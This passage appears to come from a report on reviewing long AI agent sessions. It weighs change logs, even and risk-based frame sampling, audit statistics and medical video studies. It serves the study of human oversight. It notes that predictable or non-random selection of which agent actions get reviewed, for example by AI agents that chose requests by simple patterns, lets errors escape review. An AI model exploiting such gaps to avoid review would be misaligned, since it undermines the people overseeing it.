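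The nearest evidence from people comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of HANSEL, which saved participants time without a measurable change in accuracy. In 54 of the 56 trials with HANSEL, participants went to the evidence pages immediately after reading the agent's answer, even though a step-by-step account of the agent's actions was also available. They rated the highlighted evidence 4.79 out of 5 for usefulness and the step-by-step account 3.36.

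Every system of this kind starts from a claim, so it can't help with something the agent never mentioned. No claim mentions the archived supplier, so it would have no link. Software could instead list the actions that no claim refers to, but if reports mention only a tenth of the agent's actions, that list would be almost as long as the log.

### Listing what changed

A reviewer could instead work from a list of changes to the system's records. Accounting programs commonly keep an audit trail of who changed what and when, and software could build a timeline from that trail without using any text from the agent. For the payment session, the list might include these lines:

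| Time | Record | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 14:09 | Payment 4 | Created: 1,580.00, one time |
| 14:22 | Supplier 31 | Status changed from active to archived |
| 14:31 | Payment 9 | Created: 640.00, repeats monthly |

The whole session would take up 13 lines, one for each payment and one for the archived supplier, compared with 120 steps or 1,200 frames. Those lines would include both errors that the agent's text left out. The stray click would show up through its effect, whatever the agent meant to press. The ticked box would show up as a property of the saved payment, even though the agent never touched it. If the agent reported a payment but never submitted it, that payment would have no line, and a reviewer expecting 12 payments would count 11.

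The list shows more of these errors, but the reviewer still has to notice them. "Repeats monthly" would probably stand out among 11 one-time payments, but the 1,580 would not unless the software also displayed the amount from the invoice. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left most of the silent defects unfixed even though they had the faulty code in full view.

There is little evidence for this approach. VeriCUA's check of the phone's media store shows that software can catch a side effect this way. Kim and colleagues want future versions of LEDGER to track file changes and test runs directly instead of having a model infer them. But no study seems to have given people a list of changes from a long computer-use session and counted the errors they caught.

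The method also needs access to the records. A company can read the audit trail of its own accounting program, but usually not that of an airline's website or a supplier's ordering page. For those, it would have to rely on screenshots or on confirmation emails from the other business.

Even with access, a reviewer who compares only the records from before and after the session could miss something important. If the agent sent a payment and then cancelled it, the two versions might look almost the same, although the supplier may have received notices of both the payment and the cancellation. A continuous trail would include each change. It would also include changes that other people made during those 40 minutes, so the agent should have its own user account. Otherwise a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent or a colleague archived the supplier.

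## Should frames be sampled evenly or by risk?

When a reviewer can't get a list of changed records, the review depends on screenshots, and a company has to decide which ones to show. It could use a plain sampling rule instead of software that looks for visual change or relevance. The rule could keep frames at even intervals or favour steps where a mistake would be expensive, such as payments.

Sampling by risk shows more of the consequential errors, even if the risk estimates are crude. But it can permanently hide some kinds of error unless part of the sample is random. The argument for this comes mostly from arithmetic and financial auditing, because no study seems to have compared risk-based and even sampling with people reviewing agent sessions.

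### One frame in every 20

Suppose the software keeps one frame in every s and picks its starting point at random from the first s frames. An error stays on screen for d frames in a row. There are s possible starting points, and if d is no larger than s, exactly d of them lead to a kept frame that shows the error. So

show rate = d ÷ s, up to a maximum of 1

A view with 60 of the payment session's 1,200 frames keeps one in every 20. The wrong amount is visible for four frames, so its show rate is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. Using time instead of frames gives the same rate, since the amount is visible for 8 seconds and the kept frames are 40 seconds apart.

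Drawing 60 frames completely at random does slightly worse. Each frame has a 5% chance of being selected, so the chance of missing all four frames with the wrong amount is about 0.95⁴, and the show rate is about 18.5%. Both methods keep the same number of these frames on average, but the random draw sometimes picks two of them, and the second adds little.

Here is how the show rate under even sampling depends on the budget and on how long the error is visible.

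| Time on screen | 30 frames | 60 frames | 120 frames | 300 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 8 seconds | 10% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 20 seconds | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 seconds | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The view would need 300 frames, a quarter of the recording, to be certain of showing the wrong amount. A fixed number of frames is also less likely to show a brief error as sessions get longer. With 60 frames from a two-hour session, the chance of showing an 8-second error is only 6.7%.

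Even sampling is certain to capture the "repeat monthly" box if the form stays open for at least 40 seconds, but it has only a 7.5% chance of capturing a "Supplier archived" message that lasts three seconds.

Even sampling can also coincide with the agent's timing. If the agent spent exactly 200 seconds on every payment, a frame every 40 seconds would capture each payment at the same five points, and the view would show either all 12 amounts or none. The software can avoid this by taking one random frame from each block of 20. This lowers the chance that the view shows the wrong amount to 19% at worst.

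### Spending the budget on payments

Suppose the recorder saved one screenshot for each of the 120 steps, and the reviewer has time to view 20. Even sampling gives every step an inclusion probability (chance of being picked) of 20 ÷ 120, or 16.7%.

A risk-based rule could instead show all 12 payment submissions and draw the other eight steps at random from the remaining 108. Each of those 108 steps then has a 7.4% chance of being shown (8 ÷ 108), so the chance of showing the stray click that archived the supplier falls by more than half.

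This rule may not even help with the 1,580. If the agent typed it three steps before submitting the payment, the screenshot of the submission may show only the bottom of the form. The evidence would then be in the typing step, which has a 7.4% chance of being in the view under this rule, compared with 16.7% under even sampling.

A better rule would keep the last screenshot in which the amount is readable. Keeping both the typing step and the submission for every payment would take 24 screenshots, four more than the budget allows.

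### When the risk-based rule shows more

A step's expected loss is the chance that it contains an error multiplied by what the error would cost. Assume for now that each step's own screenshot shows any error in it. A session has N steps, the budget is n, and the rule flags K steps and shows them all. The proof needs three fractions:

- k = K ÷ N, the flagged steps' share of all steps
- q, the flagged steps' share of the total expected loss
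- r = (n − K) ÷ (N − K), the inclusion probability of the other steps

Even sampling gives every step the same chance, so it shows a fraction n ÷ N of the expected loss, however the loss is spread. Since the budget n equals K + r(N − K), that fraction can also be written as k + (1 − k)r. The risk-based rule shows all of the flagged loss and a fraction r of the rest, which is q + (1 − q)r. Subtracting the first from the second gives

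advantage of the risk-based rule = (q − k)(1 − r)

When the budget is smaller than the session, r is below 1, so the advantage is positive exactly when q is greater than k. That is, the flagged steps must carry a larger share of the expected loss than their share of all steps. In the payment session, 12 of the 120 steps are flagged, so k is 10%.

| Share of expected loss in the 12 flagged steps | Loss shown by even sampling | Loss shown by the risk-based rule |
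|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 35.2% |
| 80% | 16.7% | 81.5% |

This threshold is easy to meet. Flags assigned at random would break even on average, and the payments in an accounting session very likely carry at least a tenth of the risk.

The formula also works for the number of errors, but it can give a different answer. If payments carried 80% of the expected loss but only 5% of the errors, the risk-based rule would show 81.5% of the loss and 12.0% of the errors. The rule would then be better for preventing losses, but it may not be better for learning how the agent goes wrong.

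### The closest test on agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared even sampling with a rule that favours informative moments, and found almost no difference. The study collected 931 sessions in which agents used phone apps, and people labelled each one a success or a failure. An AI judge saw either evenly spaced screenshots or a selection that favoured events such as text entry, a switch between apps or the agent's final action.

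With eight screenshots per session, the judge was right on 89.6% of sessions with even sampling and 89.3% with event-based selection. Its verdicts differed between the two methods on 57 sessions, and it was right on 30 of these with even sampling and 27 with event-based selection. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 1.3 percentage points in favour of event-based selection to 1.9 points in favour of even sampling, so a large difference is unlikely for this judge and these sessions.

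But these sessions differ from the payment session in important ways. The judge also received a list of every action, so it could probably have read a typed amount whichever screenshots it saw. It was told to focus on the main goal and not to fail a session for extra actions after the goal was met, so it might well have passed a session in which the agent archived a supplier. The event-based rule favoured typing and navigation without considering how serious a mistake would be. Most of the sessions were also short. With a limit of 48 screenshots, only 12 of the 931 were long enough for the two methods to choose different frames.

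The study gives better evidence about image size. With roughly equal compute, the judge was right 90.6% of the time with up to 48 screenshots and 86.6% with up to 192 smaller ones. Hardly any sessions had more than 48 screenshots, so the drop must come mainly from the smaller images. The show rates in the first table therefore assume that images don't shrink as the budget grows.

### How auditors combine the two

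Financial auditors have long faced the same choice, because they can rarely check every transaction. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public company audits, lets them test every item, select specific items or take a sample. They might select items that are above a certain amount, look suspicious or have a history of error. Under the standard, auditors can't extrapolate the results from items selected this way to the rest.

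A companion standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, explains how to combine the methods. Auditors should examine every item that is too risky to leave out, such as one that could contain an intolerably large error by itself. They can sample the rest, as long as every remaining item has a chance of being selected.

This is the same design as the 12 payments plus eight random steps, and auditors commonly use it. *Thematic Review Audit sampling* (2023), by Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, found that all seven large firms it examined let their teams test key items first and then sample the rest. However, teams rarely recorded why an item counted as key, and when they did, the reason was usually its size. A company reviewing agents could easily make the same mistake by choosing payments for their amounts and overlooking steps that have no amount, such as archiving a supplier.

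Auditors can also make the chance of selection proportional to value, so that a payment of 10,000 is ten times as likely to be chosen as one of 1,000. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that most errors are zero or small but a few can be large, so it makes sense to sample in proportion to the largest error an item could contain. In financial auditing, that limit is the item's reported value.

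In agent sessions, weighting by the reported value makes an entry that is far too small unlikely to be selected. Suppose the 12 amounts that the agent entered total 24,000 and a reviewer can check three payments. The entry of 1,580 has an inclusion probability of 3 × 1,580 ÷ 24,000, or 19.8%, compared with 22.9% if the agent had entered the correct amount, 1,850. If the agent had typed 18.50 by mistake, the probability would have been about 0.25%. Weighting by the amounts on the invoices avoids this problem.

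The best weights would also reflect how wrong each item is. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, studied how to estimate the share of a company's recorded money that is misstated while checking as few transactions as possible. They show that, under a standard approximation, the best chance of selection at each draw is proportional to

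recorded value × fraction of that value that is misstated

Nobody knows the second factor before checking, so an auditor can either sample by value alone or replace the fraction with an AI system's risk score. In simulations, sampling by value needed fewer checks than sampling uniformly. Adding a score that was always within 10% of the true fraction reduced the number of checks further.

Real scores come with no such guarantee. For such scores, Shekhar and colleagues choose the sample without using the score, then use the score only to make the estimate more precise. If the score is unrelated to the errors, their method gradually stops using it. This is a sensible way to treat an untested risk score for agents. However, their method was meant to measure total misstatement, and a reviewer of payments mainly wants to find the bad ones.

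### Errors with no chance of appearing

If the company drops the eight random steps and shows only payments, the step that archived the supplier has no chance of being shown, no matter how many sessions reviewers check.

Say the agent archives a supplier by mistake in 20 of 1,000 sessions. If each of those steps has a 7.4% chance of being in the view, the chance that at least one appears is

1 − (1 − 0.074)²⁰ ≈ 79%

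If reviewers notice only 40% of the archived suppliers they are shown, the chance that they discover the problem is still about 45%. If the inclusion probability is zero, both figures are zero, no matter how many sessions the company reviews.

The company would also struggle to notice that its rule was at fault. Its reviewers would report no archived suppliers, which could look like evidence that the agent never archives any. If the company updated the risk score using the errors that reviewers found, these steps would still score zero. The guarantee in the auditing simulations excludes this case by assuming that every score is within 10% of the truth, so an item that contains an error can't score zero.

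Existing risk scores for agents miss many bad runs. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes software that watches web agents and tries to stop runs that are going wrong. The best version detected about 44% of the bad runs on each of two test sets when the rate of wrongly stopped runs was limited to 20%. A score that can use the complete recording should do better, because this software had to decide before the run ended. It would still be unwise to assume that anything such a score leaves unflagged is safe.

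None of these rules can select a step the agent skipped, either. The PCAOB similarly warns auditors that they can't find omitted entries by sampling the recorded ones. They have to start from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents. To find a payment the agent forgot, a reviewer should sample the invoices and look for the payment that matches each one.

### Keeping a share for chance

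To detect the kinds of errors the risk score misses, the company should reserve part of the budget for a random sample of the steps it did not flag. The company has to fix this share in advance, because in a busy session the flagged steps can use up the whole budget.

For example, a session might have 120 steps, 20 of which are payments. If a 20-step view showed every payment, it would have no room for the other 100 steps. If the company reserves five places for those other steps, each payment has a 75% chance of being included (15 of 20), and each other step has a 5% chance (5 of 100).

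With this protection, the view shows less of the expected loss. If the payments account for 80% of that loss, spread evenly among them, the share shown falls from 80% to 61%. But the protection lets the company check whether the 80% estimate was right.

If the main aim is to estimate the total loss, Neyman allocation, a standard formula, gives a starting point for the size of the random share. It divides the sample among groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its values. Suppose losses have a standard deviation of 180 among the 12 payments and 20 among the 108 other steps. Both products are 2,160, so each group gets ten of the 20 places. The other steps get half the places because there are so many of them, even though each one is much less risky.

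The company could also divide the random share by type of step, reserving some of it for deletions or changes to settings. The human reviewers for *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of agent sessions, sampled events from each category, including rare ones, so that they didn't check only frequent and easy cases.

But covering every category of risk doesn't guarantee a good sample. *MemRiskBench* (2026) tested ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks in a benchmark for agents. Samples that covered every category still missed at least one high-risk model about half the time. A different selection method found all the high-risk models, but it used information about how well the tasks distinguished between the models, which a reviewer of a new session wouldn't have.

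The random share also needs a real random draw. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested AI agents told to send about 1% of customer requests to human review, chosen at random regardless of content. When the requests had no identifying number, four models selected none of 384. Across 2,304 answers given without supplied random numbers, the models selected 78 requests, and every selection followed a simple pattern, such as a request number divisible by 100. Anyone who knew the pattern and controlled the numbers could have avoided review.

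People are also unreliable at picking at random. The FRC warns that items picked "haphazardly" carry a greater risk of bias than a random sample, and its inspectors found audit teams that had recorded haphazard selections as random. A random number generator solves both problems. The draw should happen after the session ends, so that the list of steps a person will see isn't available to the agent while it works.

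### Estimating the errors outside the view

A random share also lets a company estimate how many errors its reviewers never saw. The usual method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after the statisticians who published *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952). It divides each error found by the inclusion probability of the step that contained it and adds up the results:

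estimated total = sum of (errors in each step shown ÷ that step's inclusion probability)

Suppose a company reviews 100 sessions like the payment session, with all 12 submissions and eight random steps from each. Its reviewers find six errors in the submissions and four in the random steps. The submissions had an inclusion probability of 1, so those errors count once. Each of the other four counts 108 ÷ 8 = 13.5 times. The estimate is

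6 ÷ 1 + 4 ÷ (8 ÷ 108) = 6 + 54 = 60 errors

Payment submissions account for 60% of the errors in the raw count but 10% in the estimate. A company that relied on the raw count might spend its time improving the wrong part of the process. In *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, Strief and Meeden explain that a sampled unit's weight is usually thought of as the number of units it represents. Here, each randomly chosen step represents 13.5 steps.

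Montaquila and Kalton, in *Sampling from finite populations*, give a short proof that the method is right on average. Suppose a step contains y errors and has an inclusion probability of π. It adds y ÷ π to the estimate if sampled and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is π × (y ÷ π) = y, the true number of errors in that step. Adding these averages across all steps gives the true total.

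The proof fails for any step with an inclusion probability of zero, because its errors are never counted in the estimate. If the company had shown only the payments, its estimate would have been six, with no sign that the other 54 might exist.

Auditors use the same arithmetic. In a PCAOB example, an auditor checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds $3,000 in overstatements. Each item had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so the projected total is $60,000. The auditor then adds any errors from the group in which every item was checked, just as the six payment errors are added to the 54.

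The estimate of 60 is very uncertain because most of it comes from four errors. If those errors occur independently, a 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 20 to 145. Estimates of money lost can vary even more, because a single loss of 270 in a randomly sampled step would add 3,645 to the total.

Finding no errors in a random share is also weak evidence that there are none. If eight steps sampled from one session contain no errors, the error rate among the steps they represent could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With 800 error-free steps from 100 sessions, the limit falls to about 0.4%, which still allows about 40 errors among the 10,800 steps. The random share is therefore much more useful for learning how an agent behaves over many sessions than for showing that any one session is error-free.

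This works only if the company records the inclusion probabilities when it makes the selection. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents and the software that runs them, is a useful example. It deliberately includes more imperfect runs than perfect ones in its main annotation sample, usually 60 and 20 for each combination of model and software, and stores every run's inclusion probability. Researchers can then study failures closely and still correct for oversampling them.

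The estimate also covers only errors that reviewers would notice. PCAOB notes that auditors can fail to recognise a misstatement in a document they have examined, and that examining every document wouldn't prevent this. If the reviewers in the example notice only 40% of the errors in what they review, the best estimate rises from 60 errors to 150.

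## What happened when doctors read selected frames of long recordings?

Doctors have scored condensed and full readings of the same recordings, which nobody seems to have done for long agent sessions. The recordings come from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a camera that photographs the small bowel as it passes through. A typical recording has about 50,000 images and takes between 30 minutes and two hours to read, according to Devanand, Caranfil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool in Detecting Key Small Bowel*. A lesion (a patch of damaged or abnormal tissue) may appear in only a few of those images.

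The results depended heavily on which software selected the frames. When doctors saw only 100 frames per patient, they made about a quarter fewer diagnoses. With other software that also removed most of the images, they did about as well as with the full video, and in some studies better.

### How much doctors miss in the full video

Condensed views are more likely to match full readings when the full readings are poor, as they often are. In *How many capsule endoscopy cases can be read before accuracy is affected?*, Beg, Card and colleagues (2018) asked 32 people to read six recordings in a row. The 16 experienced readers found 48% of the lesions on a list drawn from two experts' readings, and the 16 novices found 21%.

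The experienced readers became less accurate after a single recording and stayed at that lower level. Neither how tired they said they were nor a test of alertness predicted how well they did. People also sped up, reading the sixth recording about 25% faster than the first. Faster playback was associated with lower accuracy, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation.

Doctors also disagree about what they see. In *Inter/Intra-Observer Agreement in Video-Capsule Endoscopy*, Cortegoso Valdivia, Deding and colleagues (2022) gathered 479 comparisons between readers and rated the agreement good or perfect in only 23%. When the same person read a recording twice, the figure was 36%.

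This is a problem for any test of a condensed view, because researchers need a reference standard, a list of lesions they treat as correct. If that list comes from one doctor's full reading, the condensed view can't outperform the full reading. Any extra lesion the condensed view reveals counts as a false alarm, and any lesion that both readings miss is left out of the results.

The second problem can be large. Beg, Wronska and colleagues, in *Use of rapid reading software to reduce capsule endoscopy reading times*, tested Omni Mode, which removes only duplicate images, and saved an average of 24.6 minutes out of 42.5. Both readings found 936 lesions, but the full reading missed 647 that the shorter one found, and the shorter one missed 539 that the full reading found. If the two readings missed lesions independently, the number that both missed would be about

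647 × 539 ÷ 936 ≈ 373

The full reading would then have found about 59% of all lesions, compared with 70% of those on the researchers' list. The true share is probably even lower, because a lesion that is hard for one reader to see is usually hard for another.

### A hundred frames per patient

The TOP100 tool picks the 100 frames most likely to show disease. Devanand and colleagues took 1,374 examinations that experts at a Sheffield hospital had already read in full. Another expert, who hadn't seen the original reports, read only the 100 selected frames from each. The full readings gave a diagnosis in 36.0% of examinations, compared with 27.5% for the TOP100 readings.

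The first column of figures below is the sensitivity of TOP100, with the full reading as the reference standard.

| Finding | Share of the full reading's findings that the TOP100 reading also had | Share of the TOP100 reading's findings that the full reading also had |
|---|---|---|
| Active bleeding | 64.0% | 71.1% |
| Clusters of enlarged blood vessels (angioectasia) | 58.2% | 74.2% |
| Ulcers | 55.3% | 81.8% |
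| Erosions (shallow sores) | 43.1% | 60.2% |
| Narrowed sections | 38.6% | 70.8% |
| Wasted bowel lining | 36.3% | 65.2% |
| Tumours and polyps | 20.2% | 68.0% |
| Pouches in the bowel wall | 13.0% | 75.0% |
| Bulges | 8.8% | 50.0% |

The last column shows that in about 40% of the cases where the TOP100 reader reported erosions, the original report didn't mention any. The study counts these as false alarms because it uses the original report as the reference standard, but some may have been real erosions that the first reader overlooked. No third reader checked, so some of TOP100's apparent misses may also have been mistakes in the full reading.

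Still, disagreement between doctors is unlikely to explain the whole loss. If TOP100 had lost nothing, two experts of similar ability should have made about the same number of diagnoses, even if they disagreed about individual patients.

The loss also depended on what the doctors were looking for. Among patients examined for polyps or a suspected mass, the share with a diagnosis fell from 56% to 28%. Among patients with visible bleeding, it fell only from 34.0% to 29.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital that tested TOP100 only on bleeding patients could have concluded that it was nearly as good as a full reading.

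### Did TOP100 miss the lesions that stand out least?

An earlier study suggests that TOP100 is more likely to select red lesions. Giordano, Escapa and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-aided capsule endoscopy (TOP100) in overt small bowel*, studied 111 patients who had recently bled. Reading with TOP100 took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 23 for the full video. The TOP100 reader found all 12 cases of active bleeding and 189 of 207 clusters of enlarged vessels, but only 8 of 14 varices (swollen veins), which look bluish. Detection rates in the larger Sheffield study followed a similar order, with bleeding highest and bulges, which often look like the tissue around them, lowest.

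But colour doesn't explain everything. TOP100's sensitivity for tumours and polyps was 50% among the Sheffield patients examined for polyps or masses, compared with 20% overall. Those patients may have had larger or more numerous growths, which would give the software more chances to pick a frame showing one.

Devanand and colleagues also didn't report whether the missed tumours appeared in the 100 frames. The reader may have seen a bulge in a frame and mistaken it for an ordinary fold, which is easier to do with a still image than with a video in which the camera moves past. The low figures for tumours and bulges could therefore mean that the selected frames often left them out, that the reader often overlooked them in the frames, or both.

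Software may also pick out different lesions than a person would. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026), doctors who read the full video without help found 91% of polyp-like lesions but only 61% of angioectasias, which are often small and flat. TOP100 did much better on angioectasias than on tumours and polyps. The two studies used different reference standards, so only the order of their detection rates is comparable, but the reversed order suggests that software can drop lesions that a person would have found easily.

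A tool that selects similar kinds of frames might work well on some agent errors. It would probably keep a frame with a large red error message but drop the payment form with 1,580 on it, even though a person comparing that form with the invoice would easily see the mistake.

### Most misses were on the screen

Express View is software that removes redundant images and is designed to keep those that show disease. *New Generation Express View* (Piccirelli, Mussetto and colleagues, 2022) found that it cut the number of images by 94.8% and the median reading time from 71 minutes to 13. The study's data also allow the show rate and the notice rate to be calculated separately.

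They analysed 122 patients. One doctor read the full video, and a doctor at another hospital read the shortened one. The two readings agreed on 105 patients, and three experts reviewed the other 17:

- In seven patients, only the reader of the shortened video had found a lesion. The experts decided that all seven lesions were real.
- In ten patients, only the reader of the full video had reported a lesion. The experts decided that one of these was not a lesion. Seven were visible in the shortened video, but its reader had missed them. The software had cut the other two.

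The published sensitivity of Express View was 86% before this review and 97% afterwards, but the two figures measure different things. The 86% is the share of patients found positive in the full reading whom the Express View reader also identified. The 97% is the share of positive patients whose lesion was visible in the shortened video, whether or not the reader noticed it.

The experts' decisions give 78 patients with a lesion. The shortened video showed the lesion in 76 of them, and its reader noticed it in 69, so

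catch rate = show rate × notice rate = (76 ÷ 78) × (69 ÷ 76) = 69 ÷ 78 ≈ 88%

The reader of the full video found 71 of the 78, or 91%. Express View saved more than four-fifths of the reading time and found nearly as many. In seven of its nine misses the lesion was on the screen, so better frame selection could have prevented only the other two.

The experts didn't recheck patients on whom both readers agreed, including 43 whom both had cleared. Any lesions that both readers missed would lower all of these rates except perhaps the show rate. Shortening the video didn't raise the notice rate, which was about 91% in both versions.

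### Why some readers did better with fewer frames

In one study, doctors identified more patients with lesions when they used ProScan, software that shows only the frames in which it suspects a lesion and draws a box around the suspected lesion. *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding* (Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues, 2024) reports the test, which covered 133 patients. Mean reading time fell from 33.7 minutes with the full video to 3.8 with ProScan. A board of five experts reviewed every video and found relevant lesions in 105 patients. Readers of the full video missed 22 of these patients and readers with ProScan missed 7, according to *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan*, the summary by FDA, the US regulator, of its review of the software.

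The doctors who did the full readings worked at each patient's own hospital and had access to the complete medical history, so the comparison didn't obviously favour ProScan. But readers with ProScan played the images at 2 to 5 frames per second instead of 10, which gave them two to five times as long to look at each one. The boxes also showed them where to look. The study can't separate the effects of the boxes, the slower playback and the shorter video, so a company that wants the same benefit for its reviewers probably shouldn't copy only the frame removal.

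ProScan also selected frames liberally. In a separate test that the FDA described, it flagged at least one image in 56 of 89 patients whom experts considered normal. In the study by Spada and colleagues, doctors rejected all such false alarms. TOP100 has less room for false alarms, because each one takes up one of its 100 places.

Similar software also saved time and raised sensitivity in other studies. *Conventional small-bowel capsule endoscopy reading vs proprietary artificial intelligence auxiliary systems* (Cortegoso Valdivia, Fantasia and colleagues, 2025) combined six studies, including the one on ProScan by Spada and colleagues. The software cut the number of images 24- to 51-fold in the four studies that reported it, and mean reading time fell from 56.7 minutes to 4.7. In the four studies that reported sensitivity per patient, it was 93% to 100% with the software and 75% to 89% without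 it. But the sensitivities are probably too high for both methods, because in four of the six studies experts reviewed only the cases on which the two readings differed.

Finding more lesions may not lead to better treatment. Al-Juhani, Alzaki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, reviewed eight studies and found none that measured whether patients got treatment sooner, needed fewer transfusions or bled again less often.

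### Marking frames instead of dropping them

Software can draw boxes around suspected lesions without removing any frames. The reader can then, in principle, still catch whatever the software misses.

Miyazono and colleagues tested SEE-AI, which works this way, on 249 recordings. Two doctors each read about half of the recordings with boxes and the other half without. With boxes, they found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions, compared with 86.4% without. The mean reading time fell from 17.9 minutes to 13.7, a 23% reduction, which is much smaller than in the studies where software hid most of the images. Here too, both percentages are probably too high, because the 1,550 lesions include only those found in at least one of the two readings, with a third doctor deciding the disputed ones.

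The doctors had the complete video, but every lesion they recorded while using SEE-AI was one the software had marked with a box. This may be because the software marked nearly everything there was to find. It drew an average of 1,470 boxes per recording, and 63% of them didn't correspond to a confirmed lesion. But the boxes may also have drawn the doctors' attention away from the rest of the picture. In the readings without boxes, doctors found 18 lesions that were missed in the readings with boxes. These lesions were often partly hidden by bubbles, debris or the edge of the picture.

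If the second explanation is right, keeping the full recording available is a weaker safeguard than it appears. People in the Magentic-UI study of three summaries also seldom went back to the full trace. A reviewer who sees the 12 payment amounts outlined might give little attention to the "repeat monthly" checkbox beside one of them, even though it is in plain view.

In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a capsule with a camera at each end, which produced an average of 96,700 images of the small bowel. Software removed 84% of them and drew boxes on suspected lesions in the rest. Reading time fell by 52%, from 38.1 minutes to 18.3. Two experts who read every case provided the reference standard, so either method could have outperformed the other.

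Mushtaq and colleagues report sensitivities of 95.3% with the software and 96.5% for the full video, which would mean a very small loss. But they also report that the experts made a diagnosis in 128 patients, and that readers missed 6 of them with the software and 19 with the full video, which gives sensitivities of 95.3% and 85.2%. The 96.5% seems to be in the wrong row of their results, because it matches the share of the full reading's diagnoses that were correct. The full video's sensitivities in the three largest groups of patients, between 82.5% and 86.2%, also support the lower figure.

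The software therefore probably improved detection by about ten percentage points. Some of that gain could come from memory, since the same doctors read every recording twice, always starting with the full version. They did the second reading a few weeks to several months later.

The US regulator, the FDA, prefers marking important frames to leaving out the rest. ProScan can show only the frames it has flagged, but the FDA says doctors should always carefully review the entire video. Doctors who follow that advice will lose much of the time saving that Spada and colleagues measured.

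### An ulcer looks like an ulcer in any patient

The biggest difference between capsule recordings and agent sessions is that experts can label lesions in advance. Three gastroenterologists labelled each image in ProScan's training data, and two more experts settled disagreements. The lesion images came from 1,476 patients. The software could then recognise an ulcer in a new patient because ulcers look broadly alike.

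A wrong payment has no such consistent appearance. The screenshots of the 1,580 and the archived supplier could show correct work if the invoice or the user's request were different, so software can't learn to recognise these errors from labelled screenshots alone. Some agent errors do look much the same each time, such as a failed upload or a message that a bank has declined a payment. It should be feasible to train software like ProScan to detect those.

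Removing duplicate frames is also safer in capsule recordings of the bowel than in screen recordings. A slow-moving capsule takes many nearly identical pictures of the same lesion, so Omni Mode can discard some of them and still show the lesion. In a screen recording, the only frame that shows a wrong amount can look so similar to other frames that it is removed as a duplicate.

Most of these studies also used doctors who had read hundreds of capsule recordings and had a short list of lesion types to find, which a person checking an agent's work doesn't have. The 91% notice rate in the Express View study is therefore probably too high for agent sessions.

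The benefit of reading selected frames first also depends on how common errors are. Giordano and colleagues recommend a full reading whenever TOP100 shows nothing significant, because 8 of the 35 patients whom it appeared to clear had a lesion with a high risk of bleeding. In their study this would still save a lot of time. If we treat the median times as averages, each patient would need 1.9 minutes for the 100 frames, and 35 of the 111 would need another 23 minutes:

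1.9 + (35 ÷ 111) × 23 ≈ 9.2 minutes per patient

That is 60% less than reading every video in full. The rule works because about three-quarters of those patients had a serious lesion, and TOP100 usually found one. If only one payment session in 100 contains an error, a condensed view will correctly show nothing wrong in almost all sessions. The same rule would then require a full review of nearly every session, and the condensed view would only add work.

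## When is the time saved worth the errors missed?

When errors are rare, a company saves time only if it reviews most sessions in the condensed view alone, so it will miss some errors that a full review would have caught.

Reviewing condensed recordings is worthwhile when the time saved is worth more than the losses from the additional errors missed. It is especially useful when a company has more sessions than its reviewers could watch in full, because shorter reviews let them cover more. Full review is usually better for the few sessions in which one mistake could be very expensive.

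No study seems to have measured how much the catch rate falls for long agent sessions, so the costs and catch rates in the examples below are invented. A company would have to measure its own.

### The break-even loss

A condensed view pays for itself when

reviewer cost per minute × minutes saved > share of sessions with an error × loss per error × fall in catch rate

The left side is the value of the time saved per session, and the right side is the average extra loss per session. The fall in catch rate is the catch rate with the full recording minus the rate with the condensed view.

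Suppose a reviewer costs $1 a minute and needs 40 minutes for a full review but only 8 for a condensed one. The condensed view then saves $32 per session. If 5% of sessions contain an error, and reviewers catch 70% of errors with the full recording and 50% with the condensed view, they miss an additional error in 1% of sessions (5% × 20 percentage points). Over 100 sessions, the condensed view saves $3,200 and leads reviewers to miss one more error, so it saves money overall only if a missed error costs less than $3,200 on average.

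The underpayment of 270 in the payment session is far below that, if the amounts are in dollars. The monthly payment of 640 would total $3,200 after five unwanted payments, so the size of the loss depends on how soon someone would otherwise notice.

The answer also depends on what the company can still undo. Missing an error matters only to the extent that catching it would have prevented a loss. If a payment can't be recovered, finding the error in the next day's review prevents little with either view. For consequential actions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest making the agent wait for explicit verification.

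When errors cause only small losses, even a condensed review may cost too much. In this example, it costs $8 per session and catches 0.025 errors on average, so it is worth doing only if an error costs more than $320. Condensed review is the best choice from there up to $3,200, and full review is best above that.

The break-even loss changes a great deal with the assumptions. This table keeps the saving at $32 per session.

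| Sessions with an error | Catch rate falls by 5 points | Falls by 20 points | Falls by 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $64,000 | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| 5% | $12,800 | $3,200 | $1,600 |
| 20% | $3,200 | $800 | $400 |

The break-even loss depends just as much on the time saved. In the HANSEL study, people finished successful checks 22% faster, well below the 80% saving assumed here. Saving 22% of a 40-minute review is worth $8.80, which would lower the break-even loss from $3,200 to $880.

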